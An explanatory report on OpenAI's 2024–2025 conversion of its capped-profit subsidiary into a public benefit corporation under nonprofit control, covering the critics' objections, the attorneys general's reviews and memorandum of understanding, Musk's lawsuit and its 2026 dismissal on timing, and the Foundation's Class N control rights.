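# OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025: the public benefit corporation and nonprofit control

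## The capped-profit structure and the two plans to replace it

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and has sold stakes in a for-profit subsidiary since 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and to end the charity's control of it. Former employees, academics and California charities objected, while the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that ended the charity's control, and on 28 October 2025 it announced the finished structure. The charity is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

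Much of the dispute concerned whom the people running OpenAI must legally serve and who can sue them if they do not.

### A charity with a for-profit subsidiary

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI, Inc. (the nonprofit) in Delaware in December 2015. An American charity has to state a purpose in its founding documents and use its property for that purpose. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the nonprofit's original statement of purpose, which committed it to fund AI research and to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In 2020 the nonprofit adopted a new purpose, "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", and dropped the words about open source. By artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI means a system that works largely on its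 own and does most jobs of economic value better than people can.

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for another's benefit. Directors of a charity owe this duty to the charity's purpose, whereas company directors owe it to the company and its shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991) that people who control a charitable corporation have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring, relied heavily on that decision. The duty benefits the public, but Delaware law makes the attorney general responsible for enforcing it.

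Donations paid for OpenAI's early research. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) puts the cash donations at $137 million, less than a third of which came from Musk. Amazon also gave $1.8 million in computing credits and discounts, and Microsoft and Google gave at least $50 million each. The critics' letter puts the donations at $130.5 million. By 2019, OpenAI thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI.

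OpenAI responded by creating a subsidiary that could take investors' money, which *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, and everything above it belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first backers was 100 times their investment. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor and expected lower multiples in later rounds. The first round raised over $100 million from backers who included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested $1 billion later that year. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

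The nonprofit kept control through OpenAI GP LLC, a wholly owned company with the power to run the for-profit. The for-profit's operating agreement, quoted in a follow-up letter by Not for Private Gain (2025), required the mission to "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI warned investors and employees of such terms in a large purple box at the top of their paperwork. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft also gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, which left the nonprofit to govern that technology.

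The nonprofit's board used this control most conspicuously in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees backed Altman, who soon returned, and directors who had opposed him resigned. The petition to California's attorney general cites the episode as proof that the board could no longer control the business in practice. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors and a tighter policy on conflicts of interest. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) reports that investors balked at nonprofit control after the firing.

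### The public benefit corporation as a legal form

Delaware introduced the PBC in 2013. Companies that use the form include Amalgamated Bank, the education platform Coursera, and OpenAI's competitors Anthropic and xAI (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*).

A PBC is a for-profit company with ordinary stockholders. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The statute does not rank the three. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested, and not such that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which gives them wide latitude. They owe no duty to the people the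 public benefit is supposed to help.

Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. OpenAI reported a value of $300 billion in spring 2025, so while it stayed unlisted, plaintiffs would have needed a combined stake of around $6 billion.

The critics conclude in their petition that a PBC is allowed to act for the public good, while a charity is required to. This slightly understates the statute, which says that directors "shall" balance the three interests. The critics' argument about enforcement is stronger. In their follow-up letter, they said they had found no reported case in which stockholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

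### The December 2024 plan

OpenAI set out its first plan in its post of 27 December 2024, beginning with its need for funding. The 2019 estimate of $10 billion had proved far too low. Large companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and OpenAI took this as a measure of what pursuing its mission would cost.

According to the post, investors wanted to back OpenAI but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Press reports cited in the petition said that investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 could convert their money into debt if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure the full $40 billion in a round led by the Japanese group SoftBank.

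OpenAI's last complaint was that, under the existing structure, its directors could not "directly consider the interests" of the investors whose money the mission needed. The company added that the structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the business.

OpenAI therefore proposed to convert the for-profit into a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the capped-profit company for PBC shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would also hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI expected it to become one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

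The need for capital and the demand for conventional equity are reasons to replace capped interests with ordinary shares. Neither explains why the nonprofit had to give up control, since a company can issue ordinary shares and still have a controlling owner. The argument for giving up control rested on the complaint about the board, and critics focused on that part of the plan.

### The critics' case

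The petition reached California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 9 April 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) counted about 60 members in the coalition, which the San Francisco Foundation and the advocacy group LatinoProsperity led. Other members included the California Endowment, the James Irvine Foundation, the Asian Law Caucus and the political arm of the California Teamsters. The coalition asked Bonta to investigate, to sue to stop the restructuring, and to have the nonprofit's assets valued at no less than $97.4 billion, the amount Musk and other investors had bid for them in February. It also wanted those assets moved to charities fully independent of OpenAI.

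The Not for Private Gain letter, dated 17 April, went to Bonta and to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. Ten people who had worked at OpenAI signed it, among them Page Hedley, Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Aaronson. So did the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and law professors including Lawrence Lessig. The signatories urged the attorneys general to question OpenAI about its reasons and to stop the restructuring. They also asked for the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and for a nonprofit board with the staff, budget and expertise to oversee a company of OpenAI's size.

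Both groups started from the rule in charity law that a charity must use its assets for the particular purpose for which it received them, not for another good cause. They cited *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), in which a California appeals court stopped a charity that had long run a hospital from spending its assets on medical clinics instead. The court considered whether the new use fit the charity's purpose, however desirable that use might be. On this reasoning, a large foundation for health and education would be admirable but the wrong use of the nonprofit's assets, because the nonprofit exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity.

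The letter's signatories argued mainly that the nonprofit pursues that purpose by controlling OpenAI. "No sale price can compensate for loss of control," they wrote, because no amount of money could buy back comparable influence over a leading AI developer. They compared the plan to a charity for nuclear safety selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works. They added that, by OpenAI's own description, the nonprofit would only exchange one economic interest for another, so it would be getting wealth it already had and nothing for giving up control.

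The letter's signatories listed six safeguards that the plan put at risk. The existing structure put the mission ahead of profit, let an attorney general enforce the directors' duty to that mission, capped investors' returns, required most of the board to be independent, and gave the nonprofit ownership of any AGI. The sixth safeguard was a promise in OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that this governance kept OpenAI focused on its long-term mission, and the signatories asked what had changed since.

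The signatories responded to the complaint about the board by saying that directors could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so advanced the mission, but could not favor investors at the mission's expense. If OpenAI wanted directors to be free to do that, they argued, the restriction was working as intended. They also rejected the claim that the nonprofit lacked room for charitable work, pointing to its grants of over $10 million in its 2020 fiscal year and $2.6 million in 2023.

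OpenAI's best counterargument is that if it falls behind for lack of capital, companies with no charitable duty will build AGI, and the nonprofit will control a company that trails them. The letter's signatories conceded that competitive position might matter indirectly to the mission. But the argument assumes that humanity does better if OpenAI builds AGI first, and the signatories thought the main reason to believe this was OpenAI's legal duty to the public, which the plan would remove. They also cited reports of shortened safety testing and of an unkept promise to give a fifth of OpenAI's computing power to a safety team. Their reply is strong against a plan that ends the nonprofit's control but weaker against one that keeps it and only simplifies the shares.

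The letter overstated the problem when it warned that, in a PBC, only shareholders with a financial motive to favor profit could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit. The nonprofit would also have been a large shareholder, very probably above the 2% threshold for suing, and its directors would still have answered to the attorneys general. The nonprofit could therefore have sued to protect the mission, though under a test that favors the company's directors.

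The two groups also wanted different remedies. The petitioners no longer trusted the nonprofit's board and wanted the assets transferred elsewhere, with control counted as part of their value. The letter's signatories wanted the nonprofit to keep control and have a stronger board.

### OpenAI's reply to the petition

OpenAI's lawyers answered the petition on 15 May 2025, ten days after the company announced that the nonprofit would keep control. In their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), they called it "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control. Lovely pointed out that the petition had correctly described the plan as it stood in April. The lawyers did not argue that ending control would have served the mission.

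They did contest the charge that the nonprofit had let private parties take its assets. They wrote that in 2019 the nonprofit transferred certain assets to the new subsidiary in return for a capped stake, which an independent valuation had found to be worth as much, plus the right to everything above the caps. They said the nonprofit still held these interests, which were now its main charitable assets. If the valuation was sound, this is a good answer on the 2019 transfer, but it doesn't settle how much the nonprofit should receive for the same interests when the caps disappear.

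The lawyers rejected the petition's comparison with the 1990s, when California required hospitals and health insurers that became for-profit to endow independent foundations. They said that those cases relied on a statute specific to health facilities and that the nonprofit was not converting to anything. To show that a charity may own a profitable business, they cited the Mozilla Foundation, whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser. They also disputed that an enforceable charitable trust existed, a question then before a federal court in Musk's lawsuit.

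The letter was more specific than the December post about the need for capital. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and Google $75 billion. Many potential investors had declined to join OpenAI's recent rounds because it could not offer them ordinary equity. Lovely contrasted this with a Bloomberg report that investors had oversubscribed the October 2024 round. Both can be true, since an oversubscribed round can still lose particular investors, but the report weakens the suggestion that the old structure was depriving the company of capital.

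### The May 2025 plan

*Evolving OpenAI's structure* (OpenAI, 2025) announced the reversal on 5 May. The for-profit would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it and be a large shareholder. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote that the directors had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of the two attorneys general. Neither Taylor nor Altman, whose letter to employees accompanied the announcement, said which, if any, of the critics' arguments had persuaded them.

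The table compares the two plans with the structure they were meant to replace. The May entries include the details that OpenAI's lawyers added on 15 May.

| | Structure since 2019 | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's board | The nonprofit's board governs the company through a manager company it owns | OpenAI did not say; the nonprofit would lose control | The nonprofit alone, which could also remove directors at any time |
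| Whose mission binds the company | The nonprofit's, ahead of profit | OpenAI's mission as the public benefit, in balance with other interests | The same mission and the same balance; any change needs the nonprofit's consent |
| Profit caps | Returns above the cap go to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares; OpenAI did not spell out what would happen to the caps | No caps; everyone holds ordinary stock |
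| What the nonprofit does | Governs the business and makes small grants | Owns shares and funds health care, education and science | Controls the business, owns shares and funds similar work, including public services |

The largest change is who appoints the board. According to O'Brien and Beaty, Taylor told reporters that the same people would probably sit on both boards at first. With shared directors, the nonprofit would hardly need its power to dismiss them day to day, but it would also have few people in a position to notice when the company departed from the mission.

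The May plan, like the December plan, would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, "but doesn't in a world of many great AGI companies". If many firms share the market, returns above 100 times an early investment are less likely, so the nonprofit gives up less by trading away its claim to them. But the caps were also meant to limit the incentive to pursue profit. In a 2021 interview that the April letter quotes, Altman worried about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better". Competition does not weaken that incentive and may well strengthen it.

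Altman said SoftBank had reaffirmed its commitment of up to $30 billion after the reversal, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). He said that being a "fully normal company" might make fundraising easier but that the new plan was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed. This undercuts the December case for ending nonprofit control, because investors accepted ordinary shares in a charity-controlled company.

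SoftBank's finance chief said on an earnings call that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". Lovely took this as a sign that the nonprofit was losing much of its real control while appearing to keep it. Taylor, by contrast, described the revised arrangement as "extremely close" to the existing one, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

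In a follow-up letter, which The Star's *Group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring raises concerns about new revamp plan* (2025) dates to 12 May, members of the Not for Private Gain group called the new plan a possible "step in the right direction" but explained what they thought was missing. Under the old structure, they argued, the nonprofit managed the company, and the company's own rules put the mission first. A controlling shareholder ordinarily has much less power. It can elect directors, sometimes remove them, and vote on major transactions. The directors it elects have the same duties as any others, so in a PBC they must still weigh profit against the mission. If the nonprofit dismisses directors for deciding that the balance favors profit, their successors face the same facts under the same law and may have to decide the same way.

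That argument is probably overstated, since the Delaware statute lets directors strike the balance in many ways, and a nonprofit that chooses the directors can choose people who favor the mission. But favoring the mission would be optional for those directors, whereas the old operating agreement had required it. The group therefore asked for a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission above every other interest. It also asked for either an independent means of enforcement or stronger powers for the nonprofit, starting with the power to dismiss directors and executives. Three days later OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit could remove the PBC's directors. They did not offer a clause putting the mission first, and described the directors' duties as the three-way balance that Delaware law already required.

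## What the attorneys general and Elon Musk could enforce

The critics who wrote to the attorneys general in spring 2025 had no good way to sue OpenAI themselves, because enforcing a charity's purpose is mostly an attorney general's job. Some courts also let donors sue over the terms of their gifts. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated changes to the restructuring without suing to stop it. Elon Musk, one of the nonprofit's largest early donors, sued but lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had waited too long.

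### The two reviews

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings has authority over the nonprofit because it is a Delaware corporation. She represents the people a charity is supposed to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California has authority because the nonprofit operates and holds assets there. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI states that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office is responsible under state law for protecting charitable assets and ensuring that charities follow their founding documents. This responsibility covers charities from other states that do business in California.

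Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of a possible conversion but before OpenAI published its plan in December. Her office hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis & Company, to analyze the deal. She wanted to keep the mission ahead of investors' financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and get it fair treatment, both in money and in access to OpenAI's technology. The December plan would not have kept the nonprofit in control. Even a plan that did could still have given it too few shares.

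The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for OpenAI's reversal in May 2025. That fits OpenAI's statement that it had talked with both offices. Neither attorney general had sued, but a lawsuit could easily have lasted past SoftBank's deadline at the end of 2025, so OpenAI had good reason to avoid one.

Both offices then spent months on the revised plan. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization, the exchange of capped interests for ordinary shares, on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed the memorandum of understanding (MOU) on 27 October, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had investigated for a year and a half and won concessions on safety, the use of charitable assets and keeping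 OpenAI in California. Jennings conditioned her decision on commitments about the boards and safety that largely match California's. Her announcement contains no valuation from Moelis, so the public cannot check the financial advice she received.

### How the California memorandum binds OpenAI

The MOU is a contract between Bonta's office and the nonprofit. OpenAI Group PBC is not a party, although many of the terms describe what the company will do. The nonprofit therefore has to use its control of the company to make it comply.

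In return for the nonprofit's commitments, Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization, provided that OpenAI had left out no material fact, that no change in its business made its information out of date, and that the nonprofit's board approved the deal. He relied on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, so the MOU records no finding by his office that the price was fair. A final clause states that he relied solely on what OpenAI had told him and waived none of his rights.

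If OpenAI misled Bonta, these conditions release him from his promise not to object. They were more useful before the deal closed, because investors and employees now hold ordinary shares in the new company. A court would probably hesitate to take those shares away, even if it found that OpenAI had withheld information.

For later changes, the MOU gives California a warning period. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to any of the following:

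- a change of control of OpenAI Group PBC
- a change to the company's mission
- an amendment that would end the nonprofit's sole right to appoint the company's directors, or materially weaken its special shares
- a move of either organization's headquarters out of California

The notice must include every material fact. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the three-week period. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal and charge the nonprofit for reasonable costs. But the MOU does not give the attorney general a veto. To block a change, the office would have to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it, and three weeks is a short time to prepare such a case. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes, though Jennings's announcement does not specify a period.

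Regular meetings should give California some information before it receives a formal notice. Senior people from the company must be available to meet every quarter, and members of the nonprofit board's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations and its progress toward the mission.

Either side can take a dispute over the MOU to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone. But it sets no penalties, and because no judge approved it, breaking a term would not be contempt of court. The attorney general would first have to sue OpenAI and win. The MOU applies only to its two parties, so the foundations and former employees who opposed the restructuring cannot enforce it.

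Another clause preserves each party's rights in any other transaction or lawsuit. Bonta's agreement not to object therefore did not settle Musk's claims, which were still pending. It also left Bonta free to act on other conduct by OpenAI.

Both attorneys general kept their ordinary powers over the nonprofit. They can investigate it and sue if its directors neglect the mission or misuse its assets. But they gave up the chance to block the recapitalization and test the deal publicly in court. No judge examined what the nonprofit received for its old interests or decided whether the law allowed the exchange. A lawsuit might have answered those questions, but the attorneys general could have lost both the case and the concessions they obtained by negotiating.

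### Whether a donor may sue

Musk first sued in a California state court in early 2024, Fortune (2025) reported, and filed a federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, on 5 August. That November he added Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, and his AI company xAI as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant. The amended complaint had 26 claims, some under antitrust law, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The complaint also named California Attorney General Rob Bonta as a defendant because he had not answered a request to join as a plaintiff.

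Musk's central claim was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use assets only for the charitable purpose for which the donor gave them. A gift can create such a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would be open source. He had no written contract. When Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers asked why not, his lawyer said Musk's relationship with Sam Altman had been "built on trust".

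OpenAI argued that even if a trust existed, Musk had no right to enforce it. Until 1964 only California's attorney general could sue over a charitable trust. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as its trustees. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue the UCLA Foundation over the terms of a gift endowing a chair in heart and chest surgery. Some doubt remained about donors' right to sue because California courts follow the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of the law. Its second edition expressly denied donors that right, but the third grants it.

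Gonzalez Rogers followed the third edition, provisionally in March 2025 and at greater length in January 2026, in the District Court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of Musk's money had passed through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors legally own the money and only take the donor's advice on where to send it. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any interest in the gifts. The judge also rejected this argument, noting that Musk had advised the funds to pay OpenAI and they had done so. She reasoned that if using such a fund ended a donor's right to sue, many charitable trusts would lose a means of enforcement.

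Her reasoning helps other donors, but a federal trial court's reading of California law does not bind California's courts. Her ruling also gave Musk much less power than an attorney general has, because he could sue over his own gifts but not on behalf of the public. He and Zilis had tried to sue on the nonprofit's behalf over self-dealing, meaning transactions in which a charity's directors have a personal financial interest. The relevant California statute allows such suits by the attorney general, the charity itself, its current members, directors and officers, and anyone with "relator status", which is the attorney general's permission to sue. Musk and Zilis fitted none of these categories, so the judge dismissed the claim. They had asked Bonta for relator status, but he refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

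### The order of March 2025

Musk had asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped the conversion until trial. He had to show that he was likely to win, that waiting would cause irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favored an order. His evidence of a trust was mainly emails. In September 2017 he told the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a "firm commitment" to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

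On 4 March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for an injunction. She found the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough, partly because OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit. She wrote that whether a trust existed was a "toss-up".

The judge was more sympathetic to Musk on what would follow if a trust existed. She said an injunction would then serve the public interest, and that using the public's money to fund a charity's conversion into a business would cause irreparable harm. But she said Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets weakened his claim of such harm. Because the full case was unlikely to be ready before 2027 or 2028, she offered to hold a trial on the conversion in fall 2025, possibly with contract claims.

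Commentators disagreed about what the "toss-up" referred to. In the order, the doubt concerns the trust itself, and a footnote accepts Musk's right to sue for the purposes of the motion. However, a forum post, *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely as saying that the judge had found Musk's right to sue uncertain. The Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest read the order more accurately in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He took the judge to mean that there "might well be a charitable trust" but that she needed more evidence.

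### The claims that reached trial

The trial started in late April 2026, six months after OpenAI completed the recapitalization. The judge had split the case in April 2025, leaving the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for a second phase. In January 2026 she let four claims against OpenAI go forward: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud (a breach of a duty of trust that misleads someone) and unjust enrichment. The case summary in AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* lists only two of these claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

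One claim against Microsoft also survived, alleging that it helped OpenAI breach its duties to donors. Musk had to show that Microsoft knew of the breach. The judge pointed to a 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open project so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

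Musk wanted about $130 billion paid to the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the dismantling of the for-profit, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion. A win for Musk could have undone much of what the attorneys general had just accepted.

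Musk said that Altman and Brockman had promised him a nonprofit and taken his money on that basis. In January 2026 the court put his contributions at about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. The March 2025 order had put the total above $44 million. His best evidence of the founders' intentions came from Brockman's private notes. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit with a social mission. If they converted three months after claiming to be committed to the nonprofit, he wrote, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". The notes are strong evidence that Brockman was not being candid with Musk, but weaker evidence of a trust. A trust depends on the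 terms Musk attached to his gifts, and he had made most of those gifts by November 2017.

OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit forever. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported its argument that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control of the company. OpenAI's lawyers said that his donations were unconditional and that he had proposed a for-profit that he would control. The January order gives some support for this, since Musk had suggested in the 2017 discussions attaching OpenAI to Tesla "as its cash cow". Altman also accused Musk of trying to hobble a competitor to benefit xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

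### A verdict on timing

Musk first had to show that he had sued in time. California allows three years for claims such as breach of charitable trust and fraud, and the judge applied a two-year limit to unjust enrichment. The period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk sued in August 2024, so claims with a three-year limit were too late if he knew, or should have known, about the wrong before August 2021.

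OpenAI had a good deal of evidence that Musk did. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the terms of the planned for-profit in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. Microsoft's investment became public in July 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Musk answered that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden the extent of the change. Altman assured him in a March 2019 message that investors "should never expect a profit". There was no evidence that Altman had told him how high the profit cap was, or that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its intellectual property into the new company. Musk said he understood the full picture only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. Gonzalez Rogers found in January that a jury could reasonably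 believe either account, so the question of whether Musk had sued in time had to go to trial.

The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and deliberated for less than two hours. On 18 May 2026 they found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding.

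SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) reported that the claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. That claim depended on the breach Musk alleged against OpenAI and arose from the same events, so evidence that he had known of those events for years counted against both claims.

The verdict form covered only timing, The Decoder reported. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken it. The finding was about what Musk himself knew, so it also left open whether an attorney general could bring a similar claim.

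Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He wrote that the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. That goes too far, because a ruling that one donor sued too late does not make the conduct lawful. The German broadcaster DW reported that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an appeal would be difficult because timing was a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by substantial evidence. Even if Musk won on timing, he would still have to prove that the trust existed.

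## How the nonprofit controls the company since October 2025

The OpenAI Foundation chooses the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, must approve certain changes to the company, and oversees its safety decisions through a committee of the Foundation's board. The nonprofit managed the business under the capped-profit structure, but it no longer does. On most commercial questions, the company's directors weigh profit against the mission, as the directors of any public benefit corporation would.

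### Class N shares and the power over directors

The Foundation controls the company through Class N Common Stock, a special class of shares that only it holds. It also holds ordinary shares, which made up about 26% of the company when the deal closed. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the Foundation could sell that whole stake and still control the board. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of charities, unions and philanthropic groups.

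The California Attorney General's MOU gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the Foundation the power to remove them, but doesn't call that power "sole". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* incorrectly reports both powers as exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the critics' assessment of the finished deal, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but stockholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

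Investors would find it hard to dismiss directors against the Foundation's wishes. If every ordinary share carries one vote, holders of about nine-tenths of the shares the Foundation doesn't own would have to agree. They would need the votes of Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of the company at closing. Even if they succeeded, the Foundation would appoint the replacements. But the Foundation's protection shrinks if it sells shares or the company issues new ones. Directors may also pay more attention to investors who can dismiss them.

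The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- change the article of its certificate that states the mission
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- amend its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

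These rights protect the structure from change, but the Foundation has a say over budgets, contracts, lobbying and the choice of chief executive only through the directors it appoints. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk, found that the October 2025 bylaws require two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Under the old structure, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing directors who refused to act, but that would be slower and more conspicuous than the vote that removed Altman in 2023.

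The MOU also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Foundation's Class N shares, which would end its appointment power and approval rights. The directors would have to show that surrendering the shares served the mission, and an attorney general could sue if it didn't. California's 21-day warning period for a change of control should also apply, although the MOU doesn't explicitly define surrendering the shares as a change of control.

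### The mission-only rule

OpenAI Group's certificate allows the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest."

In May 2025, critics had asked for a certificate that puts the mission above every other interest, and the rule gives them part of that. By November, the group Not For Private Gain ranked the rule among the most important improvements on the December 2024 plan, but regretted that the rule doesn't expressly cover other decisions where profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

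Directors who must consider only the mission can still take risks. The mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, so they can count the good a model might do as well as the harm. They may decide that OpenAI should release a dangerous model because a less careful competitor would otherwise take the lead. They cannot, however, justify the release by arguing that investors need the money.

The rule also doesn't restore the nonprofit's old claim to AGI. The company can now sell AGI like any other product, and Microsoft has rights to it until 2032. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the critics' assessments, called this a "poignant loss" in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die*. The Foundation can still block an unsafe AGI system, but it has no separate right to decide who profits from a safe one.

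The attorneys general preserved OpenAI's Charter, including its promise to assist a safety-conscious rival. The MOU requires the company to publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. But Not For Private Gain noted that the promise is missing from the company's certificate of incorporation, and thought it had to be there to bind the company legally.

### Whether OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission

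In early 2026, critics accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission during the restructuring. The claim is true of its tax filings but not of the nonprofit's legal purpose. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the mission statements in the nonprofit's annual US tax returns. The 2022 and 2023 returns described the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The 2024 return, released in November 2025, described it as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Returns from before 2022 also mentioned safe AI, but did not use the word "safely".

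Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, wrote that it was a sign that profit had become a higher priority. Ebrahim also thought it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for safety when neither organization's mission mentions it.

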